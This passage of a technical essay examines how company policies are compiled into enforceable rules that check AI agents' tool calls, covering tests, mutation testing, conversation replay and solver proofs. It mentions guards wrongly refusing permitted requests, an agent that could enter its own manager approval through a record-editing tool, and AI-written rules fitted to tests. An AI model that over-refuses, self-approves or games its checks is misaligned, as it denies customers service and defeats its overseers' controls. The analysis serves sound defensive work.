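Cedar's validator, like any check that looks only at the rule and the tools, does not receive the policy sentence that the rule came from. It can establish that a rule is able to work, but not that the rule matches that sentence. If the airline's policy had said that basic economy flights can always be modified, and the model had still produced a rule prohibiting changes to them, the check would have accepted the rule.

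The airline's policy, for example, has a separate clause that lets customers change cabin even on a basic economy booking if they keep their flights. The tool `update_reservation_flights` handles both cabin and flight changes, so the basic economy rule blocks both. In the conversations that Yu and colleagues examined, the rule wrongly blocked requests from customers who only wanted a better cabin.

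The rules they had written by hand, and used to measure violations, contained the same mistake, because they had misread the same sentence in the same way as the language model. Comparing the two sets of rules therefore could not have revealed it. They found it by giving another language model the full policy and having it judge the refused calls. Ten of the 234 airline violations in the runs without rules were cabin changes that broke no other clause. Excluding them would lower the 66.3% only slightly, to 63.5%.

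Palumbo and colleagues use two checks that do compare rules with the prose. Their tool FORGE can have a language model translate a policy into Datalog, and they acknowledge that the translation carries no formal guarantee. The model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or get a condition wrong. The checks are:

- Coverage: every relevant requirement in the text has at least one rule that represents it.
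- Faithfulness: every rule has a requirement in the text that justifies it.

Checking coverage would have exposed a large gap in the retail rules. Of the 40 forbidden changes that got past the NOMOS engine, 21 broke one of two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules. One restricts where refunds can go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for the identical item. Checking faithfulness would catch the order rule that accepts only "stat", since nothing in the medical policy supports that restriction.

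A rule can pass both checks and still be wrong. The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" has a matching rule, and the sentence alone justifies that rule. But the exception is in a different clause, so a reviewer who checks one sentence at a time will approve the rule. A person or a language model also has to decide whether a rule represents a requirement, and a language model's decision is another prediction. Palumbo and colleagues add that a check may fail because the source text is ambiguous, not because the translation is wrong. They don't report how often their checks found either problem.

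The available figures suggest that models omit rules more often than they invent them. Wang, Poskitt and Sun designed *AgentSpec* (2025), a language in which each rule has a triggering event, conditions and a response, such as asking the user to confirm. Yu and colleagues quote its precision as 95.56% and its recall as 70.96% for rules that a language model wrote for embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body. If these terms have their usual meaning, the rules were nearly always right when they flagged something but missed 29% of what they should have flagged.

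The NOMOS rules show a similar pattern compared with the hand-written ones. In retail, the compiled rules refused 159 calls in the recorded conversations, and the hand-written rules also refused 153 of them (96.2%). But the hand-written rules refused 190 calls in total, so the compiled rules caught only 80.5% of those. For the airline, the figures were 100% and 97.4%. Both comparisons treat the hand-written rules as correct, although the cabin changes show they are not. Still, omissions deserve more attention from reviewers, because nobody may notice a missing rule, while customers complain about wrongful refusals.

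### What human review adds

A person at the hospital can decide whether 50 results is a sensible limit, but no translator can get the answer from the policy document, because it isn't there. The same person may know that doctors often place orders with routine priority, and would then see at once that something is wrong with a rule that refuses those orders.

Compiled policies can be convenient to review. The airline's ten rules fit on about a page, each next to the sentence it came from. But a reviewer who reads only such a list will probably approve the banking predicate `action_requested_by_user` as a translation of the clause against changes the account holder never requested. The predicate just checks for certain verbs, but the reviewer would have to read the function's code to find that out. Compliance staff who can read the rules may not be able to read the code, so the review also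 needs a programmer.

*Policy-as-Prompt*, a method by Kholkar and Ahuja, also links each safeguard to its source passage and includes human review. But it compiles the passages into prompts for a language model, so the safeguards are as unpredictable as any other language-model guard.

Yu and colleagues audited their hand-written rules by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, 160 calls that changed records, along with the conversations, and comparing its verdicts with those of the rules. The two agreed about half the time, no better than chance. Yu and colleagues then checked each disagreement against the records. Of the 77 disagreements over clauses that the rules covered, 30 were mistakes by the language model, such as refusing to cancel a booking made 23 hours earlier under a 24-hour limit. Three were violations that the rules had missed. After the researchers added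 rules for these, the measured violation rate in retail with the engine running rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, which means the original rules had missed about half of the remaining violations.

It is not known how reliably human reviewers find such gaps. None of these projects planted errors in a policy and counted how many the reviewers caught, although such an experiment would need few resources. The shared misreading of the basic economy clause is a reason for caution, and so is the experts' approval of a specification that an empty list could satisfy.

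Another 43 of the disagreements were about what the policy requires. Under the policies, the agent must list the details of an action and get an explicit "yes" before changing anything. If the agent lists three changes and the customer says "yes" once, the hand-written rules count the second and third changes as violations, but Claude accepted all three. The policy's wording supports either reading, so even a better translator would have to pick one, and only the company can decide which it wants. In retail, the unprotected agent broke the rules in 30.8% of its changes under the stricter reading and 13.6% under the looser one.

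## What testing a policy can show

Teams can test a policy on sample requests, much as programmers test code. Running the tests is unusually easy, but teams still have to choose the right requests and work out the right answer to each.

### Why policies look easy to test

A policy's decision depends only on the request and the facts, so a test needs only those and the expected answer. Running a test doesn't make payments or change records, and it's fast. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 3 microseconds per decision over 1,801 calls. At that speed, an engine could evaluate all 1,048,576 combinations of twenty predicates in about three seconds.

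The Python function `issue_refund` is harder to test than a policy because it reads today's date and makes a payment. To test it, a programmer has to use a fixed date and a fake payment system. If the programmer moves the check into a separate function that takes the order's age and returns "allow" or "block", the check becomes as easy to test as a policy. Reddy and colleagues wrote their Python checks in this form.

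Policy languages now have testing tools much like those for programming languages. Open Policy Agent, the engine that runs Rego, comes with a command that finds and runs unit tests. A test for the refund rule could look like this:

```
test_large_refund_needs_approval if {
  not allow with input as {
    "customer_verified": true,
    "order_age_days": 12,
    "amount_cents": 35000,
    "manager_approved": false
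  }
}
```

In an Open Policy Agent test, the keyword `with` supplies made-up facts while the test runs. It can also replace the result of another rule, so an author can test one rule without setting up everything it depends on. A very simple example in Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* ran in 328 nanoseconds. The command that runs the tests also reports which lines of the policy they evaluated, and Open Policy Agent (2022) documents an option that makes the run fail if the percentage of lines evaluated falls below a chosen threshold.

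Under default deny, a test that checks for a refusal can pass for the wrong reason. If `amount_cents` is misspelled in the test above, Rego has no amount to compare, so it can't derive `allow`, and the test passes. It would still pass if somebody raised the policy's limit from $200 to $2,000, a change that the correctly spelled test would catch. Each test for a refusal should therefore have a matching test for approval that differs in one fact. The sample tests in ManKier's *opa-test*, a copy of the command's manual page, include such a pair. One checks that Bob can read his own record, and the other checks that Alice can't read Bob's.

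These tests also take the facts for granted, so the code that calculates an order's age needs its own tests.

### A rewrite that passes its tests

Suppose a colleague finds the brackets in the refund rule hard to read and splits it into two policies:

```
// Small refunds.
permit (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when {
  context.customerVerified &&
  context.orderAgeDays <= 30 &&
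  context.amountCents <= 20000
};

// Refunds that a manager has approved.
permit (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when { context.managerApproved };
```

In English, this permits a refund if the customer is verified, the order is at most 30 days old and the amount is at most $200, and also permits one if a manager has approved it. The shop has four tests, all with a verified customer and a twelve-day-old order:

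| Amount | Manager's approval | Expected | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | No | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| $150 | Yes | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| $350 | No | Block | Block | Block |
| $350 | Yes | Allow | Allow | Allow |

All four tests pass, but the rewrite changed the rule's meaning. A manager's approval now overrides the other conditions, so with that approval the agent can refund an order from last year or pay a refund to someone who never logged in. The two versions give different results for six of the sixteen combinations of the four predicates, and in all six the rewritten rule wrongly approves the refund.

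The four tests never vary two of the rule's conditions. They look thorough because they try every combination of the other two, amount and approval, which seemed to be the complicated part of the rule. A programmer could make the same mistake in Python by writing two `if` statements that each return "allow", and the same four tests would miss it. But this policy is small enough that sixteen tests cover every combination of its predicates, and nothing else can affect its result. The Python function could also depend on a global setting or on what happened in an earlier call.

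### Knowing the right answer

Each test still needs an expected answer, and for a company's rules that answer usually comes from a person. Testers call the source of these answers an oracle.

Testing an approved refund on a 45-day-old order exposes an error in the rewrite only if the English rule applies the age limit to approved refunds. If approval overrides the limit, the refund should be allowed and the rewrite is an improvement. If the colleague who wrote the rewrite also writes the test, the test will probably repeat the misreading and pass. Ordinary code has this problem too, but programmers can sometimes check a result independently, for instance by adding up an invoice by hand. Whether to allow a late refund is the shop's choice, so it can't be checked by calculation.

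Authors need fewer answers if they test a general property. The shop could state that no refund ever goes out on an order more than 30 days old, then have a program generate random requests and look for a violation. If the program picks each of the four yes-or-no answers by coin toss, a quarter of its requests will violate this property under the rewrite, so twenty requests would almost certainly expose the mistake. The author doesn't have to think of the harmful combination but does have to state the property, which an author who believes that approval overrides the age limit would never do.

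Property tests work better for the software that applies the rules, because its correct behaviour doesn't depend on a company's wishes. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a policy layer between an agent and its tools. Its property tests check, for example, that the order of the policies doesn't matter. The researchers also deliberately broke the code that combines policies, to see whether the tests would fail. They required evidence that a matching policy changes what passes between the agent and the tool, which would also expose a refusal test that passes for the wrong reason. Cedar's designers had an even better way to check their engine's results on random inputs, because they could compare them with a formal model, but the shop has no such model of what it wants.

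### Measuring a set of tests

Coverage measures show which parts of a policy the tests have used. For XACML, Martin and Xie (2007), in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, use three. Policy coverage is the share of policies that contribute to at least one decision, and rule coverage is the same for individual rules. Condition coverage counts whether each rule's condition has come out both true and false:

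condition coverage = (conditions seen true + conditions seen false) / (2 × all conditions)

The four refund tests score 100% on all three coverage measures for the faulty rewrite. Each permit contributes to a decision, and each `when` clause is true in some tests and false in others. Requiring full coverage before every release would therefore not have blocked the rewrite.

Mutation testing is more demanding. A program makes many copies of the policy, each with one deliberate mistake, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests catch a copy, known as a mutant, if it gives a different answer from the original on at least one test. The share of mutants caught indicates how well the tests would detect real mistakes.

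Martin and Xie applied this to 11 XACML policies with between 2 and 15 rules each. Five came from Fedora, a system for managing digital archives, and the rest were mostly examples from earlier research. Their tool made a rule or condition always or never apply, turned "permit" into "deny" or the reverse, and swapped the algorithms that combine rules and policies. They tested the resulting 906 mutants with three sets of automatically generated requests. The first set was random, and the second was a much smaller subset of the first with the same coverage. The third came from a method in *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis* (2007), which reverses one rule at a time and uses an analysis tool to find a request that reveals the reversal.

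| Set of requests | Average number per policy | Rule coverage | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 88.8% | 47.1% |
| Selected from the random set | 3.6 | 88.8% | 38.3% |
| Designed to reveal reversed rules | 5.6 | 98.6% | 59.0% |

Even the designed set, which did best and covered nearly every rule, missed about 40% of the mutants. One policy also somewhat inflates its lead over the random set. None of the 50 random requests matched any rule in that policy, so the random set caught no mutants, while the designed set caught 96%. Without that policy, the average shares caught are about 52% and 55%, although the designed set uses roughly a tenth as many requests.

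The tests did worst on changes to the combining algorithms, catching fewer than 11% of them, compared with at least 90% of mutants that reversed a single rule. This fits the earlier evidence that people struggle with conflicts between rules, but part of the difference may come from how the mutants were counted. If the rules of a policy never conflict, changing the algorithm has no effect, and no test could catch the mutant. Martin and Xie counted such harmless mutants as missed because their analysis tool supported too little of XACML to identify them reliably. The true catch rates are therefore somewhat higher than reported, by an unknown amount.

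The experiment also assumes a perfect oracle, because it treats the original policy's answers as correct. In practice, a person would have to check the answer to each request, so Martin and Xie wanted small sets of requests. Cutting the random set from 50 requests to fewer than four lowered the score by about nine percentage points.

Mutation testing can miss a condition left out of a policy, because a tool can't delete a condition that isn't there. In the faulty rewrite of the refund rule, the second permit lacks two conditions. If the team applies Martin and Xie's changes to the rewrite's conditions and decisions, the four tests catch every mutant. A finer tool might delete one clause at a time, such as the 30-day limit in the first permit. To catch that mutant, the team would add a test with an old order and no approval. The rewrite correctly blocks this refund, so the new test wouldn't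 reveal the mistake in the second permit.

The original rule would have been a better starting point for mutation. The rewrite is equivalent to the original plus one extra permit, for anything a manager has approved. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes a type of mutation that targets the default decision, which applies when no rule matches. Adding the extra permit to the original would be such a mutation. All four tests would still have passed, so the team would have known to test an approved refund on an old order before anyone changed the rule.

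Martin and Xie compare their policy coverage measures to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run. A high score on either kind of measure doesn't guarantee good tests. Policies have a practical advantage in mutation testing, however. The number of mutants grows roughly in proportion to the number of rules and conditions, while for a program it grows with the number of places that use data multiplied by the number of data items. Finding the mutants of a program that behave the same as the original is generally intractable, so people have usually done it by hand. For a policy language simple enough to analyse completely, a solver could find these mutants, and for any other mutant it could find a request that gives a different result under the original policy.

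*A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) reports that most work on testing policies has concerned formal standards like XACML. There are few equivalent studies of agents, though Ravindran and Deochake did something similar when they removed whole groups of rules.

### Tests written by a language model

A language model can write the tests as well as the rules. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, built a pipeline at IBM Research that does this for guards, Python functions that check a tool call before it goes through:

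1. A language model reads the policy document, decides which statements apply to which tool, and writes examples of requests that obey and break each one. For the airline's cancellation rule, one example is an economy booking made 18 hours ago, which the customer may cancel. Another is a booking made 36 hours ago without insurance, which they may not.
2. The model turns each example into a test. If the guard would need to look something up, the model invents the answer. To test a booking for three passengers, it might pretend that only two seats are left.
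3. A language model writes the guard. A type checker and the tests report any faults, and the model tries again until all the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.

One of the researchers wrote 61 further tests of the guards by hand, and another reviewed them. The tests cover the six airline tools that change records. The guard should allow the call in 25 tests and refuse it in 36. With the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the guards passed an average of 82% of the tests when people had matched the policy statements to the tools, and 75% when a language model had done the matching. With the weakest model, the average was 31%. All of these models are old now, and current ones would probably do better.

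The gap between passing the generated tests and passing the handwritten ones has several possible causes. Some guards may have run out of attempts. Zwerdling and colleagues blame many of the wrongful refusals on invented code that stopped the guard from finishing. The method also has a general weakness, because the tests and the guard come from the same interpretation of the policy. If the model misreads the policy as saying that insurance covers every cancellation, it will write a test based on that error and a guard that passes it. Programmers run the same risk when one person writes both the code and its tests, and they reduce it by having somebody else write some of the tests.

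Each generated test also covers only one policy statement. This makes the task easier for the model, but the tests are likely to miss mistakes in how statements combine. For the refund rule, one test might check that a large refund is allowed with approval, and another that a small refund needs no approval. Both tests would pass under the faulty rewrite.

Imperfect guards can still be useful. On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden, the agent succeeded in 68.5% of attempts with the fully automatic guards and 45.0% without them. Other developers can already use the same generator through a component of Langflow, a tool for building agents, which is documented in *Policies (Beta)*.

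*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) adds a useful third kind of test, a case to which the rule doesn't apply. It uses programs to check whether coding agents follow a software project's rules, and tests each program on this kind of case as well as on one that obeys the rule and one that breaks it. Experts then review the programs. A test of the third kind could have caught the retail rule that required authentication before the lookup that authenticates the customer, by showing that the rule blocked a call it shouldn't have applied to.

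### Replaying recorded conversations

Companies that already run an agent can also take test requests from its past conversations. Yu and colleagues test the rules their compiler produces this way. They take recordings of an agent working without enforced rules and pass each tool call to the engine, along with the facts known at that point in the conversation. They then count how often each rule would have refused calls to each tool in the conversations where the agent completed its task. If a rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool in these conversations, the system flags the rule for repair.

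This exposed a mistake in an early set of rules for the telecom company in τ²-bench. The policy says to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler turned this into a rule that prohibits payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful conversations. The compiler's other checks missed the mistake because the tool and the predicate both existed and fitted together. About half of the successful conversations contained a payment request, so enforcing the rule would have disrupted many of them.

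The same rule also stopped the agent from restoring a customer's phone line while a bill was overdue. In successful conversations, it blocked none of the 44 calls to restore a line, and Yu and colleagues consider that part correct. Deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful protection, so they would repair only its connection to the payment tool.

Replay avoids much of the oracle problem by using success in the recorded task instead of a person's judgement of each call. This is a rough substitute because a conversation can end well even though one of its calls broke the policy, so a refusal isn't necessarily a mistake. For the airline, the rules refused 5 of the 6 bookings and 31 of the 43 flight changes in successful conversations, mostly because the agent had made a second change on a single confirmation. Neither refusal rate reached 90%, so the system flagged nothing.

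The flag also missed a rule that was partly wrong. The basic economy rule, which wrongly blocks some changes of cabin, refused 15 requests in the replay. At least four of those refusals were mistakes, but the flag responds to rules that refuse nearly everything. Yu and colleagues set the threshold at 90% refusals instead of 100% because the overdue-bill rule had let two requests through. They therefore fitted the threshold to the only faulty rule it has caught, and nobody knows how well it would work on others. They also didn't run the replay on AgentDojo, where their rules blocked the most legitimate work.

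Replay reveals little about wrongful approvals. The faulty refund rewrite never refuses anything that the original allows, so counting refusals would not expose it. The shop could compare the two versions' decisions on old conversations, but this would reveal the fault only if a manager had approved a refund for an old order or an unverified customer in one of them. Rare cases may be missing from the records. One of the airline's rules restricts compensation certificates, but no successful conversation contained a call to the certificate tool, so the replay could not test that rule.

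Software teams do something similar when they run a new version of a service on copies of real traffic. They have to make sure the test doesn't charge customers twice. A policy engine has no such side effects, so replay is safer and needs less preparation, provided the company recorded the facts along with the calls.

### What happens after a refusal

A recording contains only what the agent did when its calls went through. Suppose it cancelled a booking without asking the customer, then booked a new flight. In the replay, the engine refuses the cancellation, but the next recorded call was made after the old booking was gone. A live agent would have received an error and might have asked the customer to confirm, tried another tool or given up. The replay shows exactly how the engine would rule on the cancellation, but its rulings on the later calls apply to a conversation that might not have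 happened.

The refusal rates from a replay therefore don't predict how many tasks will fail. With the rules in force, the airline agent completed more tasks than before, although the replay had refused most flight changes in successful conversations. But agents don't always recover from a refusal. In the 26 airline tasks where one of Reddy and colleagues' checks refused something, the checks raised the success rate from 13.8% to 33.1%, so two thirds of the attempts still failed.

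A team has to run an agent to learn what it does after a check refuses one of its calls. The team also has to make sure the testing software handles refused calls correctly. τ²-bench scores a conversation by repeating the agent's actions on a fresh copy of the database, without the checks. A refused call could succeed there and make the score wrong, so Reddy and colleagues had to remove refused calls from the record before scoring.

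Such trials are also slower and less conclusive than tests of a policy. In Yu and colleagues' tests, an airline conversation with the rules in force took about 21 seconds on average, so 250 in sequence would take about an hour and a half. Results also vary between runs. Without checks, Reddy and colleagues' agent succeeded in 29.6% of attempts but in all five attempts on only 8% of tasks, so one successful conversation is weak evidence that a policy leaves the agent able to do its work. Reddy and colleagues ran every task five times with the checks and five times without, and found an improvement of 12.4 percentage points. When they repeated the comparison with fifteen new runs per task, they got 12.3. A regression suite for the shop's refund rule could run in well under a second after every edit, but measuring how the edit affects the agent would require trials like these.

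## Whether policies can be proved correct

A proof covers every request a policy could receive, whereas a test covers only one. People usually get such proofs from an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data can be true. To prove that a policy never pays an unverified customer, someone writes a formula that is true exactly when the policy does pay one. If the solver establishes that the formula can't be true, the property is proved. If the solver finds that the formula can be true, it returns a counterexample, which is a specific request that makes the policy pay an unverified customer.

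### The refund rewrite as a formula

The colleague's rewrite of the refund rule passed all four of the shop's tests, although it changed the rule's meaning. To compare the two versions, let each condition be a letter that is either true or false:

- *v*: the customer is verified
- *r*: the order is recent, meaning at most 30 days old
- *s*: the amount is small, meaning at most $200
- *m*: a manager has approved

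With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the two versions are:

old = *v* ∧ *r* ∧ (*s* ∨ *m*)

new = (*v* ∧ *r* ∧ *s*) ∨ *m*

Four letters give 16 cases, and the two versions permit very different numbers of them:

| | Cases permitted with approval | Without approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| New rule | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The versions are equivalent if no case makes them disagree, so the formula for the solver is:

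differ = (old ∧ ¬new) ∨ (new ∧ ¬old)

If *m* is false, both versions reduce to *v* ∧ *r* ∧ *s*, so they agree. If *m* is true, the new rule always permits the refund, while the old one permits it only if *v* and *r* are both true. The formula therefore simplifies to:

differ = *m* ∧ ¬(*v* ∧ *r*)

This can be true, for example when an unverified customer, who never logged in, asks for a $350 refund on a twelve-day-old order and a manager has approved it. The old rule denies this refund and the new one allows it. The shop's owner can see from this request that something is wrong without reading either formula, and nobody had to think of testing an unverified customer.

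Sixteen cases are few enough to list by hand, but representing conditions as letters hides any mistake in their numbers. An SMT formula keeps the amount as a number. For example, AWS's guide to Cedar mistakenly wrote "$500 or less" as `amount < 500`. Only an amount of 500 satisfies the formula for requests that `amount <= 500` permits and `amount < 500` refuses. The solver finds it by reasoning about the inequalities, without trying each amount in turn.

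What a proof is worth depends on the question. Here are three that the shop could ask:

| Question | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does every refund above $200 have a manager's approval? | Proved | Proved |
| Does every refund go to a verified customer? | Proved | Counterexample |
| Does the new rule permit the same requests as the old? | | Counterexample |

The owner would probably think of the first property first, and the faulty rewrite satisfies it. A team that proved only this property would have a policy that allows payments to strangers, even though the proof was valid. The equivalence check avoids this problem because it requires only an earlier version to compare with, not a property. But if the old rule was wrong, an equivalent new rule is wrong in the same way, and a company writing its first policy has no earlier version.

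### How Cedar policies become logic

Cedar comes with a program that translates policies into formulas, which Cutler and colleagues call a symbolic compiler. It works roughly like this:

1. It reads the schema and creates an unknown request for each action, with a variable for the principal, the resource and each piece of context. A whole number becomes a 64-bit number in the formula, and a piece of text becomes a string.
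2. It treats the application's data as unknown too. In TinyTodo, one function gives the attributes of each list and another gives the teams that each user belongs to, and the solver may choose both.
3. It translates each condition. `principal in resource.readers` becomes a statement that the user's teams include the list's group of readers. An error has its own value, so the formula also covers policies that fail to evaluate.
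4. It adds constraints that rule out impossible data, such as a team that contains itself.
5. The solver looks for a request and a set of data that make the formula true.

The fourth step was the hard one. Suppose a policy applies only if team A is inside team B and team B is inside team A. Cedar's data can't contain such a circle, so the policy never applies. A solver without that information would produce a circular membership and report a false alarm. A statement that begins "for every team" could rule out such circles, but general statements like this can keep a solver running until it times out. Cutler and colleagues noticed that any one policy refers to a limited number of users, teams and objects. Their compiler generates the constraints only for those, in this case teams A and B.

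As a result, the translation has three properties. For a comparison of two policies, they mean:

- Sound: if the solver finds no difference, there is none.
- Complete: if the solver reports a difference, it can really occur with valid data.
- Decidable: the solver can always reach an answer, given enough time.

An unsound tool could approve the refund rewrite. An incomplete one could send the shop looking for a fault that doesn't exist, and people soon ignore a tool that does this often. According to Cutler and colleagues, no earlier authorisation language had a translation with all three properties. Margrave, a tool for XACML, is sound but handles only a limited part of the language. Another, by Hughes and Bultan, is neither sound nor complete. Cedar's designers could achieve all three because they kept the language small and the compiler accepts only policies that have passed the validator.

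Cutler and colleagues demonstrate the equivalence check on TinyTodo. One policy lets every user create lists and see which lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. To simplify the policies, someone merges the two into a single permit that excludes interns. The solver returns a counterexample: Aaron, an intern, could previously see which lists he owned and now can't. The exclusion should have covered only the creation of lists.

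This example leaves out the policy that lets administrators do anything. If it were included, even the corrected merge would change a decision. An intern who is also an administrator could create lists, because merging removes the separate prohibition, which overrode other permits. Reviewers could easily miss this.

The speed of the check was measured on three example applications by replacing each policy that covered a list of actions with separate policies for each action. Translating the policies and solving the formulas took 75.1 milliseconds on average. A new action that belonged to one of the listed actions was then added to the schema. The original policies covered the new action but the separate ones didn't, so the two versions were no longer equivalent even though nobody had edited either. The solver found the difference in about 134 milliseconds in TinyTodo, the slowest application.

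That is fast enough to run after every edit. But all three applications have few policies, so the timings don't show how long thousands would take. Decidability guarantees an eventual answer, but a solver can take a very long time on some formulas.

When Cutler and colleagues published the paper, they had proved by hand that the translation was sound and complete, and were still working on a computer-checked proof. AWS has released the analysis as an open-source toolkit, which it announced in *Introducing Cedar Analysis*.

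### Solvers in everyday use

Many AWS customers have relied on such proofs without writing a formula. AWS permissions are written in their own policy language, called IAM, and AWS built a tool named Zelkova that translates IAM policies into formulas for an SMT solver. Cutler and colleagues credit Backes and others with the first analysis of this kind for IAM, which aimed to find misconfigured policies. Eiers and others later used similar formulas to count the requests a policy permits, so that people can tell which of two policies is more permissive.

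One product built on this work, IAM Access Analyzer, reports who can reach a customer's resources. Another AWS feature, S3 Block Public Access, checks whether anyone on the internet can open a storage folder. According to ITWeb, AWS chief executive Matt Garman told the company's 2026 conference that AWS had used these methods for more than a decade and that the storage check covers millions of combinations of network settings and policies.

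This is the best evidence that policy proofs work outside research papers, but it concerns questions that are the same for nearly every customer. Hardly anyone wants strangers to read their files, so AWS could write that property once and check it for everybody. A vendor can't do that for the shop's 30-day limit, because that rule is specific to the shop.

In August 2026, Google released a verifier for Common Expression Language (CEL), its own policy notation, which many cloud systems use for security rules. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives a reason to verify policies, especially those written by AI: an agent that fits its policy to the existing tests "may fail spectacularly in production". The guards that a language model rewrites until all the tests pass carry this risk.

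The German article *Google lässt den Z3-Theorembeweiser über KI-geschriebene Zugriffsregeln wachen* describes the examples in the announcement. One rule should allow network connections through ports 80 and 443, and only in the production system. An agent shortens it:

```
Before: (is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
After:   is_prod && port == 80  ||  port == 443
```

CEL, like most languages, applies "and" before "or", so the second version allows port 443 everywhere. This is the same mistake as in the refund rewrite, where a condition stopped applying to one of two alternatives. Google's verifier reports a violation and gives a counterexample, a connection to port 443 outside production.

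In another example, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a port up to 80 or one above 1024. The verifier finds a counterexample, port 81. A tester might well have missed this by trying only common ports such as 22, 80 and 8080, which all fit the assumption.

Policy authors can also state their own properties by writing what to assume and what must then follow. In Google's example, a policy controls which programs may start. The property is that if nobody has approved a request and the requester isn't an administrator, the policy must refuse to start a program with special privileges in production. The verifier finds a request that violates this property because the policy's author forgot to include a check for approval.

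Companies can add their own functions to CEL, but the verifier can't analyze them. If a result depends on such a function, the verifier reports "inconclusive". This is less misleading than a false alarm, but it leaves that part of the policy to tests and review. Google claims that every violation the verifier reports is real and reproducible. The verifier also limits how deeply it compares nested data, so that a check can't run forever.

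### When the permissions themselves can change

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine, for every system in which permissions can change, whether someone could eventually gain a particular permission. This is a different question from the ones above, so the proof doesn't show that policies can't be analysed, though people sometimes read it that way.

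They described a system's permissions as a table with a row for each user, a column for each file or other object, and a list of rights in each cell. A fixed set of commands can change the table. One command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it, and another might create a new user. They asked whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it. In the shop, the question would be whether an intern could ever gain the right to approve refunds.

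The proof shows that a suitable set of commands can imitate any computation. The table serves as the computer's memory, with a new user for every extra unit of memory, and each command carries out one step. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman arranged the commands so that the right leaks exactly when the computation finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can tell for every computation whether it will finish. A program that could always detect a leak could also tell whether any computation will finish, so no such program can exist.

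The result depends on the table being able to grow without limit. If no command can create users or objects, the table has a finite number of possible states, and a program could in principle check them all. Many real systems are also simpler than the worst case.

Cedar's solver avoids the problem by analyzing one decision under a fixed policy. Its analysis covers every possible arrangement of teams and lists, however the application might arrive at it. In TinyTodo, the solver can prove that only administrators and a list's owner, readers and editors can view the list, whatever happens to the teams. But it can't prove that Aaron will never see a particular list, because the owner may later add the interns' team to the list's readers.

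For an agent, this limit matters most when its tools can change the facts behind a rule. Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool for updating order records, which include approvals. The proof that every refund above $200 has a manager's approval remains valid, but the agent could enter the approval itself. Somebody has to notice that the two tools are connected and forbid the agent to edit the approval field. A solver can then check that no single call gets around that rule.

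Recursive rules, which refer to themselves, make even a fixed policy hard to analyse. FORGE uses them to trace influence, so a difference between two versions of its policy might appear only after a long chain of events. A tool that checks every chain of up to ten steps would miss a difference that needs eleven. No program can compare every pair of Datalog policies, and Cutler and colleagues give this as the reason an analyser for Rego, which is based on Datalog, would be difficult to build. Cedar avoids the problem for nested teams because its data lists all the teams above each user, so the policy doesn't have to follow the chain.

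A company that needs recursive rules can still test them and prove facts about parts of them, but an analyser is no longer guaranteed to return an answer.

### What it takes to prove code

Proofs about ordinary code are also possible if somebody writes down what the code should do. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) does this for Python functions that check an agent's actions. A language model turns a request such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses" into a function and a contract. It asks the user about anything unclear, or picks the likeliest meaning if no user is available. After ordinary tests, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function satisfies the contract. If the proof fails, the model revises its work and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

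The contract has a precondition, which must hold before the function runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. The usual notation puts them in braces on either side of the program:

{ precondition } program { postcondition }

For the refund check, the precondition could be that the amount is positive. The postcondition would be:

result = allow ⇒ *v* ∧ *r* ∧ (*s* ∨ *m*)

The arrow means "only if" here, so the function may allow a refund only when the conditions on the right hold. But those four conditions are the refund rule itself, so the contract is about as long as the code. A proof that the code meets its contract is more informative for a program that sorts a list, because that contract is far shorter than the code. In VeriGuard, a language model also writes both the contract and the code, so the same misreading of the request can end up in both, and the proof will still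 succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge this and say users have to check the contract by hand.

The proof also assumes that the function's inputs are correct. When VeriGuard runs, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in values such as the recipients of an email. In an example from the instructions to the model that writes the policies, the text names one recipient by email address and another only as "Dona Jhonson", but the output includes dona@example.com, an address that appears nowhere in the text. A proved function that restricts recipients would then be checking an address that the model had guessed.

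In tests on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents in ten settings, VeriGuard cut the average share of successful attacks from 51.9% to zero with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent completed 63.3% of its tasks, up from 42.1% without a defence. A guard that asked a language model about each action also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks. The proofs probably don't explain this difference. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks had already reached zero before they added the verifier.

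Functions that were proved to meet their contracts also made mistakes. On Mind2Web-SC, a benchmark of rules about who may do what on the web, VeriGuard with GPT-4.1 blocked every forbidden action, but about one in eleven of the actions it blocked should have been allowed. The verifier doesn't check the contract itself or the values the model fills in, so either can cause errors like this.

Larger programs, such as Cedar's own engine, are harder to prove correct. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain why they didn't try to verify the Rust code that customers run. The tools for verifying Rust couldn't handle much of its standard library, sometimes worked poorly on large programs, and would have forced the team to write in an unnatural style. They considered shipping the Lean model instead, but few programmers know Lean and the language lacks many useful libraries.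 So they combined proofs about the model with random tests of the Rust code.

| Part of Cedar | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding requests | 897 lines | 347 lines | 4,877 lines |
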